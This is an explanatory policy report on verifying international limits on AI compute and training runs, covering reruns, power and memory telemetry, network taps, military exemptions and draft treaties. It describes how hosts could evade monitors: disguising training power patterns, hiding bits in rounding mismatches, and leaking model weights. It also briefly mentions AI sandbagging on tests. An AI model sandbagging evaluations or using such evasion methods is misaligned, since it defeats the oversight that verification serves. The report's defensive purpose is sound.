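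Another assumption is that a check always recognizes an illicit record. If a check recognizes one only half the time, and 1% of records are illicit, the chance that 300 checks find any falls from 95% to 78%. Some frauds also affect very few records. Baker and colleagues describe a host that joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one run. If the false join is in one of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. They recommend running tests that need less computation on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's numbers.

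### Whether a rerun gives the same answer

A rerun is most useful if it exactly reproduces an honest host's answer. AI chips make this difficult because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

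In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran inference repeatedly on Nvidia chips with two widely used software packages. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips, when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the software, the exact model, the division of work among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, so the host would have to log one extra number at each step.

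There were exceptions. Some software adds numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them, so two runs can differ even on the same machine. Cankaya traced the differences to particular methods of handling compressed models, and a host could avoid those methods.

Cankaya also reproduced the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test, all of the about 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The verifier might therefore be able to check a host's work without owning the same chips. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 records a day from a large model would take roughly 30 server processors. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed was more pessimistic and put the overhead of imitating an AI chip at around 10,000-fold, which would limit the method to very small samples.

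*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that turns text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size often altered them slightly. In one compressed format, the other inputs in a batch could shift a result by as much as 0.03.

Small mismatches matter because a host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the verifier tolerates ordinary rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. A busy cluster of 200,000 chips could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

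These measurements covered inference only. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that making every training program repeatable would slow legitimate work and require constant retesting. Repeatable training is possible, since Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. But Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. In the near term, a verifier's best evidence that a state is keeping to a limit on training runs may therefore be that its chips were busy with inference.

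### Finding work that leaves no record

A hidden training run may send nothing through the outer cable until it is finished. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap on that cable doesn't prevent the run and only makes it hard to get the results out. The verifier therefore needs other ways to check whether the records account for everything the chips did.

**Chip time.** Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips do. The verifier could then calculate:

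unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − recorded work − confirmed idle time

The standard cluster has 278 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If the host can explain 95% of them, the remaining 14 million could supply about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5% of the standard run.

The hard part is deciding how long the recorded work should have taken. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. If a host reports a 100-hour job at 30% utilization, but better software could reach 45%, the job needs only about 67 hours, leaving 33 for hidden work. A host could also report the same job twice or pad its programs with calculations it never ran. The verifier can look for duplicates, but padding is harder to detect.

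*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to keep chips verifiably busy. The chips compute chains of multiplications in which each step depends on the previous result, and a verifier can check the final answer quickly. A treaty could require chips to do this whenever the host declares them idle.

**Power.** Meters can measure how much electricity the chips use, but the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power reading might not rule out. The last column below applies their fractions to the standard cluster, which needs 100 days for the run when it does nothing else.

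| Evidence | Hidden work, as a share of declared capacity | Time to finish the standard run secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Power alone, worst case | 1.16 | 86 days |
| Power alone, when the host matches the expected energy use | At least 0.41 | 244 days or less |
| Power plus reruns, under the tightest restrictions | 0.059 | About 1,700 days |

Total power is therefore weak evidence by itself, but how it changes over time may show more. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether this pattern could be found in simulated readings from a meter taking at least two measurements a second. The tests detected at least 96% of training runs that a host had declared as inference, with a 1% false alarm rate.

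They then tried eight ways to hide the pattern. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the model also needed 93% to 267% more computing to learn equally well with this disguise. If the same penalty applied to the standard run, it would take 193 to 367 days instead of 100.

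Researchers have begun testing such methods on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and other work, including training hidden within declared inference. Detection rates may fall in practice because the power of a whole data center is harder to control in reality than in simulation.

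**Connections.** The verifier can limit how much data chips exchange. Cankaya suggests dividing an inference site into pods of a few hundred chips, with taps on the links to each pod. A pod of 256 standard chips working alone for a year could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the standard run. To do more, the host would have to combine pods. If it trained a trillion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second, each full set of adjustments to the model would be 2 terabytes and take almost four and a half hours to send.

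Inspectors would still have to look for extra cables and radio links. Cankaya thinks defenses could reduce secret signals to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to zero. At one kilobit a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years to send.

A declared training site can't use such slow links. Tapping its fast internal connections is much harder, because one tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, according to Baker and colleagues. The taps would have to save only random samples, and nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from those samples that a cluster ran only its declared program.

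**Memory.** A hidden training run needs memory to hold its model. The verifier can fill all the available memory with random data and then request pieces of it from unpredictable positions. If the host is using some of that memory for something else, it must fetch the missing data from another machine. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while a request to another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds.

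The check would also erase anything already in memory, but it would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or hours if it included the built-in drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments. As far as Cankaya knows, no one has shown that a timing device on a network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

None of these methods covers a cluster in an undeclared building.

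### Telling an error from cheating

Honest data centers produce mismatches too. A host may log the wrong batch size or update its software without recording the new version. Chips also fail. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 56 a day in the standard cluster. Each failure could interrupt a calculation and leave an incomplete record.

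In Cankaya's draft, the response depends on what went wrong:

- If the host can't produce plaintext that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge.
- If the plaintext matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the case needs investigation.
- If the sealed computers disagree with one another, they release no verdict, and the two states examine the equipment.

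Even a low error rate would cause frequent false alarms. If 0.1% of honest records fail to match and the verifier checks 300 records a day, it would see about 110 false alarms a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but ignoring them all would let a host cheat in a similar number of records and blame faults. A critic of the draft raised this problem about the AI programs that Cankaya proposes for judging whether work was allowed, since they would also make mistakes.

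States could more easily tell random faults from a hidden program if they measured the normal error rate before an agreement takes effect. With a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 checks should produce about ten mismatches, give or take three. Thirty would be very unlikely by chance. The pattern of errors could also help. Random faults should be spread among many machines and kinds of work, while a hidden program might produce errors on the same servers every night.

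The verifier could next rerun the record, ask for the records around it, and examine the server that produced it. Each step would reveal more about the host's work, so the states would need to agree in advance when the verifier could take it. Cankaya hasn't specified such a procedure. The draft says only that it must end with a finding of either technical error or malice, but the available evidence may not always support either.

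Meters would also raise false alarms. If the 1% false-alarm rate in the simulations applied to every five-minute reading, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Observing for longer lowers the rate, which was 0.1% in the day-long test.

### What an army would still reveal

Hashes hide what an army's models are doing, but their number and timing show how much the army is using them. If a base normally sends a million hashes a day and sends five million one night, a rival might conclude that an operation is about to begin, and it could draw the same conclusion from power readings.

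The host could delay the evidence by using a box, sealed by both states, that records each hash immediately and releases one combined code at the end of the month. The usual method is to hash the recorded hashes in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until one remains. The host could later supply about 30 of the intermediate hashes to prove that any one of a billion records was included. The verifier would learn nothing about daily activity, but a month's delay would let a 100-day run get almost a third done before anyone could challenge its records.

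The host could also send a fixed number of hashes every hour, using filler when the base was quiet, but it would have to be able to prove, if challenged, that the filler was harmless. Keeping idle chips busy with the multiplication chains would hide changes in power use, but if the standard cluster were otherwise idle 30% of the time, the extra electricity could cost up to $49 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving detailed sensor logs at the site, where inspectors could read them under supervision.

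Sealed computers can leak information through their failures. A rival could rig its machine to give a wrong verdict as a signal of one yes-or-no fact about the data. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, beyond which the host could demand an investigation.

The plaintext creates another risk because the host must keep it for as long as the verifier may ask for it. An intelligence agency that normally deletes intercepted calls after a week might have to store them for a year, giving spies more to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days, or letting the verifier choose a random sample of hashes early so that the host can delete everything else. Either option would limit the verifier's ability to recheck old records after learning of a new way to cheat.

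## Military exemptions and what states will accept

A military that considers checks on its compute use too revealing can ask for an exemption. Governments have already exempted their armed forces from AI laws, and the standard nuclear inspection agreement lets a country withdraw some nuclear material from inspection for military use. An exemption would make it easier for governments to agree to a limit on training runs, but a government could then use it to hide the runs it had promised to limit.

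### Why arms control is rare

A state can ease its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival monitor it, so that fear does not fully explain why states so seldom limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the transparency-security tradeoff. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

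Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay to try to arm. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, it will keep the deal when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within the period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by keeping the deal, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheater is if it arms successfully than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

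Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 0.5, and λ, the chance that an attempt succeeds in each period, is 5%. The rival then needs at least a 21% chance of detecting the attempt. If the state can arm twice as fast, λ is 10% and the rival needs a 50% chance. Suppose also that satellites and spies provide only a 10% chance of detection, and that the rival would learn so much from inspections providing more than a 40% chance that it would rather attack. The two states can then agree to limit the slower weapon, using inspections that provide between a 21% and 40% chance, but they cannot agree to limit the faster one.

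In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and detection would never have to be certain. But the model also assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new strength to bargain with it. A state that secretly trained an AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for example to break into computers. If success stayed secret, one of the required detection rates in the example would rise to 25% and the other would rise from 50% to 55%.

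Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. In the Cold War, the superpowers reached their first agreement on long-range missiles once satellites could count the silos. They signed the INF Treaty only after the United States concluded that it could not accept "anytime anywhere" inspections on its own territory and dropped its demand for them.

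These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how often the tradeoff prevented a deal. The INF case also has another possible explanation. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, so a change in political judgment mattered at least as much as any change in the risk.

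### Replies to the theory

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the argument to 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies depend on the technology. Arms control fared worst where the uses were hard to tell apart and the technology was widely used, as with cyber weapons and satellites, because inspectors would need access that also revealed much unrelated to the agreement. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest that states limit behavior instead of capabilities, although a rival could then respond only after the harm was done.

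*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A project to build it would need the largest data centers, which look unlike ordinary civilian computing, and states could keep those apart from the chips that run military AI. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if only its rival races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

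10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

A state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival would cooperate, so fairly poor verification might be enough. But this result depends on the payoffs. If a government expects a payoff of 12 from racing alone, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper also acknowledges that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing.

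Other critics doubt that verification is the main obstacle. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia reject the kind of stability the United States wants, and that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Coe and Vaynman would answer that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust or shared aims. But their model applies only if both states gain something by avoiding an arms race. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a leader who expects a lasting, decisive advantage from AI has little reason to accept any monitoring.

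### What a rival would learn from military compute

A total count of military chips helps a rival decide how many chips to buy and can expose weakness, though it doesn't show the rival where to strike. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level". If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A Chinese military that is short of advanced chips would have a similar reason to hide its total, and so would an American military whose AI Arsenal has not yet been funded.

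Declaring small sites is riskier for a state than declaring large ones. Satellites can probably find a 231-megawatt campus already, so its owner gives up little by listing it. A list of 23 sites of 10 megawatts each would give a rival a set of targets that it might never have assembled on its own.

Information about timing, such as when military computing surged, loses much of its value with age. Daley warns that even combined reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, if the reports are frequent enough. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

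The models themselves are the most dangerous thing to disclose. A rival with a copy could use it and search for inputs that make it fail in battle. However, a verifier checking a limit on training needs to know how much computing went into a model, and does not need a copy of it.

Daley expects these fears to reinforce one another. A state that worries about espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt that opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. To slow this cycle, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, but calls it conjecture whether that can work against a government. How much doubt is acceptable is also a political judgment that engineers cannot make, as it was in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven.

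### Military exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. If someone later uses the same system for policing or civilian work, the act applies.

The act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the standard run. This duty falls on developers who place a model on the European market. An army that trains a model for its own use does not place it on the market, so the notifications would not provide a count of military training runs.

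The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defense. Its members also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

These exclusions are only modest evidence of what states would refuse in an arms control treaty. The European rules protect consumers and citizens' rights, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states. Nobody was offering those governments limits on a rival's military in exchange for limits on their own.

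The agreements that address military AI are voluntary. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which calls for legal reviews, testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. China also declined to endorse the "blueprint for action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts calls for states to report their chips or training runs, and none provides for inspectors.

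### Paragraph 14 and the AUKUS submarines

Nuclear negotiators dealt with the same problem more than fifty years ago. Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted inspections under a standard agreement that the IAEA published in 1972. Paragraph 14 lets a government withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fueling a submarine.

The government must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to use the material in a weapon. The two then agree on when inspections will stop and resume. While the material is outside inspection, the government keeps the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. Inspections start again when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

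No country had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Australia plans to acquire submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Each reactor probably contains hundreds of kilograms of it, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The three countries say Australia will receive the fuel in sealed reactor units and will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. In 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating an arrangement under paragraph 14.

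China objects that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover nuclear powers transferring weapons-grade uranium, and argues that all the agency's members should negotiate the terms. In 2021, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, feared that a less trustworthy country than Australia would cite the precedent and use a submarine program as cover for building a bomb, though he did not expect Australia to build one.

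The submarine fuel precedent shows that governments are willing to report the total amount of material they exempt without describing its use. The same arrangement would protect a compute agreement less well, because inspectors can compare returning fuel with what left, whereas a chip used for a forbidden run would come back unchanged.

### Four designs and one test

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP, and a government wants to move a company's run into a classified facility to exceed the limit. The government could take over all 116,000 chips, perhaps by reclassifying the building they are in. Or it could let the company stop at 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is legal, and transfer the unfinished model to chips the army already has.

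| Design | What the rival learns | If the chips move | If only the model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | No violation | No violation |
| Capped exemption | That exempt chips are below a fixed number | The state breaks the cap | The state stays within the cap |
| Aggregate declaration | Total military chips | The total jumps, or the accounts don't balance | The total stays the same |
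| Full coverage | Whether sampled work was legal, perhaps months later | Records can expose the run | Records can expose the run |

Under a full exemption, the rival might notice 116,000 chips leaving the civilian register but would have no right to ask about them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that a treaty must control any capacity large enough to violate it. An exemption of unlimited size violates that principle by definition.

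Military exemptions have worked better in other kinds of agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that imperfect monitoring can still support a deal, and that a more intrusive deal might have been impossible. A bomb made at an unmonitored base would still have needed uranium or plutonium, and inspectors were watching the plants that could make them. By contrast, an exempt military data center that already has enough chips needs nothing more from monitored facilities.

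**Capped exemption.** The army could keep a fixed number of chips in closed buildings, small enough that they could not complete the run within a year even at 100% utilization:

cap = 10^27 FLOP ÷ (2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds) = about 12,700 chips

At a realistic 40%, those chips would need two and a half years. But they could finish the last tenth of the company's run in three months, so the treaty would also have to count the computing already used to train any model brought into an exempt site. That would require checking files, which the exemption was supposed to avoid.

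The cap would also have to shrink, from 12,700 chips to about 1,400 after two years, if the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as estimated earlier. Verifying a cap that small would require much better chip accounting than exists today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and the original cap of 12,700 is 0.06% of the world total.

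Under an aggregate declaration, each state would report its total number of military chips without naming sites. If an army's total rose from 40,000 to 156,000 as the civilian register lost 116,000, its rival would see the change but not know whether the chips were training a model or running one. If the army kept reporting 40,000, the rival could challenge it over the missing chips. Quarterly reporting dates would always fall within a 100-day training run, but an annual report might arrive after the run had finished. Even so, the army could use its original 40,000 chips to finish the company's model in about a month without changing the reported total.

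This design cannot enforce a limit, but it suits the weaker agreement Daley describes, in which both states keep developing AI and warn each other about large runs.

Under full coverage, military chips would follow the same rules as civilian ones, but the army would answer challenges inside its own building and the rival would receive only the verdicts. If 12,700 military chips spent three months finishing the company's model, that work would fill a quarter of their records for the year. Ten random checks would have a 94% chance of finding some of it, under the conditions given earlier, but nobody has yet built equipment that can run such checks on training. Delaying the verdict by a year would protect military operations well, but the verdict would then arrive long after the army had finished and copied the model.

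*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would avoid the untested equipment by moving AI chips into monitored centers. According to the draft's commentary, this is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips. Moving them would require an army to give up sole control of its computers.

A neutral inspector could make full coverage easier for states to accept, and Coe and Vaynman suggest using one to ease the tradeoff. But rivals have rarely chosen a neutral inspector in bilateral deals. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral arrangements. International bodies were more common in agreements among many states, and they were the inspectors in 9 of the 13 challenge inspection arrangements in the data.

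Some commentators would exempt civilian computing instead of military computing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a system that would track only the computing used for military AI. Like a military exemption, this would leave a loophole, because an army could move its computing to a company.

### What Washington and Beijing have signaled

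President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, points toward faster adoption and more secrecy. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". It also gives officials 90 days to plan for enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities, and to issue a classified annex.

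Two of its instructions affect verification. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or block its use. A chip license that China could refuse to renew would break that rule, though a device that only recorded traffic might not. Intelligence agencies must also prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including chips and data centers, when it threatens American security or competitiveness. A Chinese general deciding whether to declare a chip count would have to assume that these agencies would receive it.

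Commentators disagree about the order's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with another June directive as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance" toward AI companies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses its promises on civil liberties as lip service. The order never mentions foreign inspection, and neither reading makes it a step toward that. The order is weaker evidence of what the United States would accept if China offered the same access in return, since the United States was also building up its forces while it negotiated the INF Treaty.

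Chinese statements are more supportive of restraint but no more specific about checks. A position paper that China submitted to a UN weapons meeting in 2021 urged major powers to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. In November, Xi similarly called for AI to remain under human control. Neither statement included an offer to count military chips or allow a visit to a military data center. Chinese officials have long argued in nuclear talks that a country with a smaller arsenal cannot safely be as open as one with a larger arsenal, and a country with fewer advanced chips could argue the same.

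China wants many governments to examine the terms on which Australia's submarine fuel is exempted from inspection under AUKUS, which makes a broad military exemption for China itself harder to justify. American negotiators could ask for the same scrutiny of any chips the Chinese military wanted to exempt, but they would then have to accept it for the Pentagon's exempted chips.

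## What an agreement could verify about state training runs

What states can verify depends on what their agreement forbids. Inspectors with a reliable chip count can show that a small military site never completed a large training run, but they can't use that count to rule out other army sites.

The table below compares six rules that the United States and China, or a larger group, might apply to state computing. The "Today" column assumes both governments agree now to use every tool that already works, including inspectors. The last column assumes several years of serious development. High confidence means the verifier would probably catch a violation before the violator gained much from it. Medium means the violator would run a serious risk of being caught, and low means it could probably escape notice. These ratings are rough judgments, not measured probabilities.

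| Rule | What the verifier must see | What can show it | What classification blocks | Confidence today | After several years' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | That no large run began without notice | Notices, power meters, insiders, records of chip use | Start dates, purpose, users | Low | Medium at declared sites |
| Ceiling on run size | All the computing that went into a model | Chip counts, training records, network taps, reruns | Code, data, models | High at sites too small to break the limit, low at large ones | Medium to high at declared sites |
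| Cap on military chips | How many chips the armed forces own or rent | Factory and sales records, inspections, seals | Purchase records, entry to sites | Low | Medium |
| No undeclared large data centers | Every large site in the country | Satellites, power supply, chip accounts, insiders | Entry, the owner's identity | Medium to high for a 231-megawatt campus, low below 10 megawatts | Little better, unless chip accounts improve |
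| Tests before deployment | That the model in use is the one that passed | Confidential computing, sealed computers | The model, where the army uses it | Low | Medium that the test took place, low that it measures the danger |
| Limits on military uses | What AI does inside a weapon or command post | Interviews, investigations after incidents | Almost everything | Very low | Low |

### Notices and limits on training runs

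When a state gives notice of a training run, its rival can check that the named site exists and is large enough. Detecting a run that the state hasn't reported is much harder. An army could start training on a cluster that normally does inference, and satellites would not show the difference. Meters and taps could eventually reveal this at declared sites. Until then, the notice rule still has some value, because an unreported run is itself a breach and the rival doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

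States could now verify a limit on the size of training runs at sites with few enough chips. About 12,700 standard chips can't complete 10^27 FLOP in a year, even at 100% utilization, provided they aren't combined with chips at other sites. Scher and Thiergart propose excluding sites too small to break the limit and concentrating on the rest. At a large site, the verifier needs evidence about the computation itself. Rerunning the computation to check it is much closer to working for inference than for training.

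The two governments would also have to agree on which computation to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also later improvements and use. Suppose a laboratory spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on initial training and another 4 × 10^26 on further training. Its total is 20% below a ceiling of 10^27 if only initial training counts, and 20% above it if further training counts too.

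### Chip caps and hidden buildings

Inspectors could start counting military chips at declared sites soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A cap also has to cover chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million leading chips that Epoch AI has not linked to an owner, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for more than eight standard clusters.

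An army that had reached its cap could also rent chips from a cloud company. The same chip might run jobs for an intelligence agency on Monday and a bank on Tuesday, and ownership records would not show the change. The cap would therefore have to cover rented chip-hours as well as chips in military buildings.

Large undeclared sites are easier to find than small ones because their cooling equipment is more distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square meters, and very few commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container.

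Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners had not tried to hide those sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state using active concealment might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Better imagery won't help much in finding a data center that looks like a supermarket, but better chip accounts might, because the verifier could use them to work out how many chips it still had to find.

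### Tests and military uses

To check compliance with a rule requiring tests before deployment, a verifier must know that a model passed and that the state then used the same model. Confidential computing can help by recording a code that identifies the tested model, which inspectors could later compare with the code for the model in use. At a military site, however, the army could submit a weaker model for testing and run another on a network that inspectors never see.

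The tests are also unreliable. MIRI observed in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A developer could train a model to score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Several years of work could produce good evidence that a test took place without showing whether passing it meant the model was safe.

Limits on particular military uses are the hardest to verify. A state can show inspectors a drone whose software waits for human approval, then replace that software a week later. Inspectors would need to examine the weapon's code, communications and orders, all of which would help a rival defeat it. After a weapon misfired or a civilian aircraft was shot down, investigators might be able to establish what happened, but only if the weapon's owner had kept accurate logs and handed them over.

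### The Oxford ratings

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the most systematic set of ratings. In it, Harack and colleagues judged six example agreements, asking how verifiable each would be now and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
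| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computing | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The rating for data center computing rises to "yes" largely because separate monitoring devices can be simple. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused work, while new functions inside AI chips would take years to spread. States could also use chip security and network devices in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not compromise both. The rating for weapons stays at "limited" because weapons move around and their owners can't safely expose them.

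Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many small data centers, so their rules would have to cover small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verifiers to miss those sites. They compared eight proposals, including Harack and colleagues', and found that the proposals paid more attention to controlling monitored chips than to finding hidden ones. Harack and colleagues would have intelligence agencies discourage false declarations. They also acknowledge open questions about the cost and difficulty of monitoring networks at scale, and say that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

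### Six layers as one system

Baker and colleagues assume that any single method may fail, so they propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors (such as power meters) combined with reruns. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

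The layers would not be ready at the same time. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The sensor layer is at an early stage, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used measurements from one H200 chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing a device for existing chips would take under two years, not including the time to install it in every data center. Costs also vary widely. A year of disk storage for a tapped data center with 100,000 chips might cost €22.5 million, while replacing four million older chips could cost $120 billion.

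Critics can fairly ask how independent the layers are. Suppose each has a 30% chance of catching a violation:

chance that at least one of six succeeds = 1 − 0.7^6 = 88%

If the state uses an undeclared building, the chip features, taps and sensors at declared sites may detect nothing. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, put undeclared computing "fully outside" the scope of their network device. The three remaining layers, which are whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence, have a combined 66% chance of detection. If the security service has also chosen staff who won't talk to outsiders, whistleblower programs and interviews both fail, leaving only the 30% chance from intelligence.

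### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what a very strict agreement might contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it to stop development of AI that could outthink and destroy humanity. Its main terms are:

- No new training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, and no further training of an existing model may exceed 10^23.
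- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- States must put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. They have 120 days to submit a register and must update it at least every 90 days.
- States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.
- If inspectors can't establish that chips are keeping to the rules, the owner must switch them off.

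The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of the standard run. A group of 116 standard chips would take 100 days to reach it, but the whole standard cluster would take only 2.4 hours. Occasional inspections would therefore be useless at a large site, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten list looser proposals, one with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and two with a limit of 10^27.

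Under the draft, military and intelligence sites would get different treatment, which could include more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for inspectors. Other parties might consider this unfair, according to the commentary. Armies would probably object more to the rule on switching chips off, since a dispute over evidence could leave them without their AI systems during a crisis.

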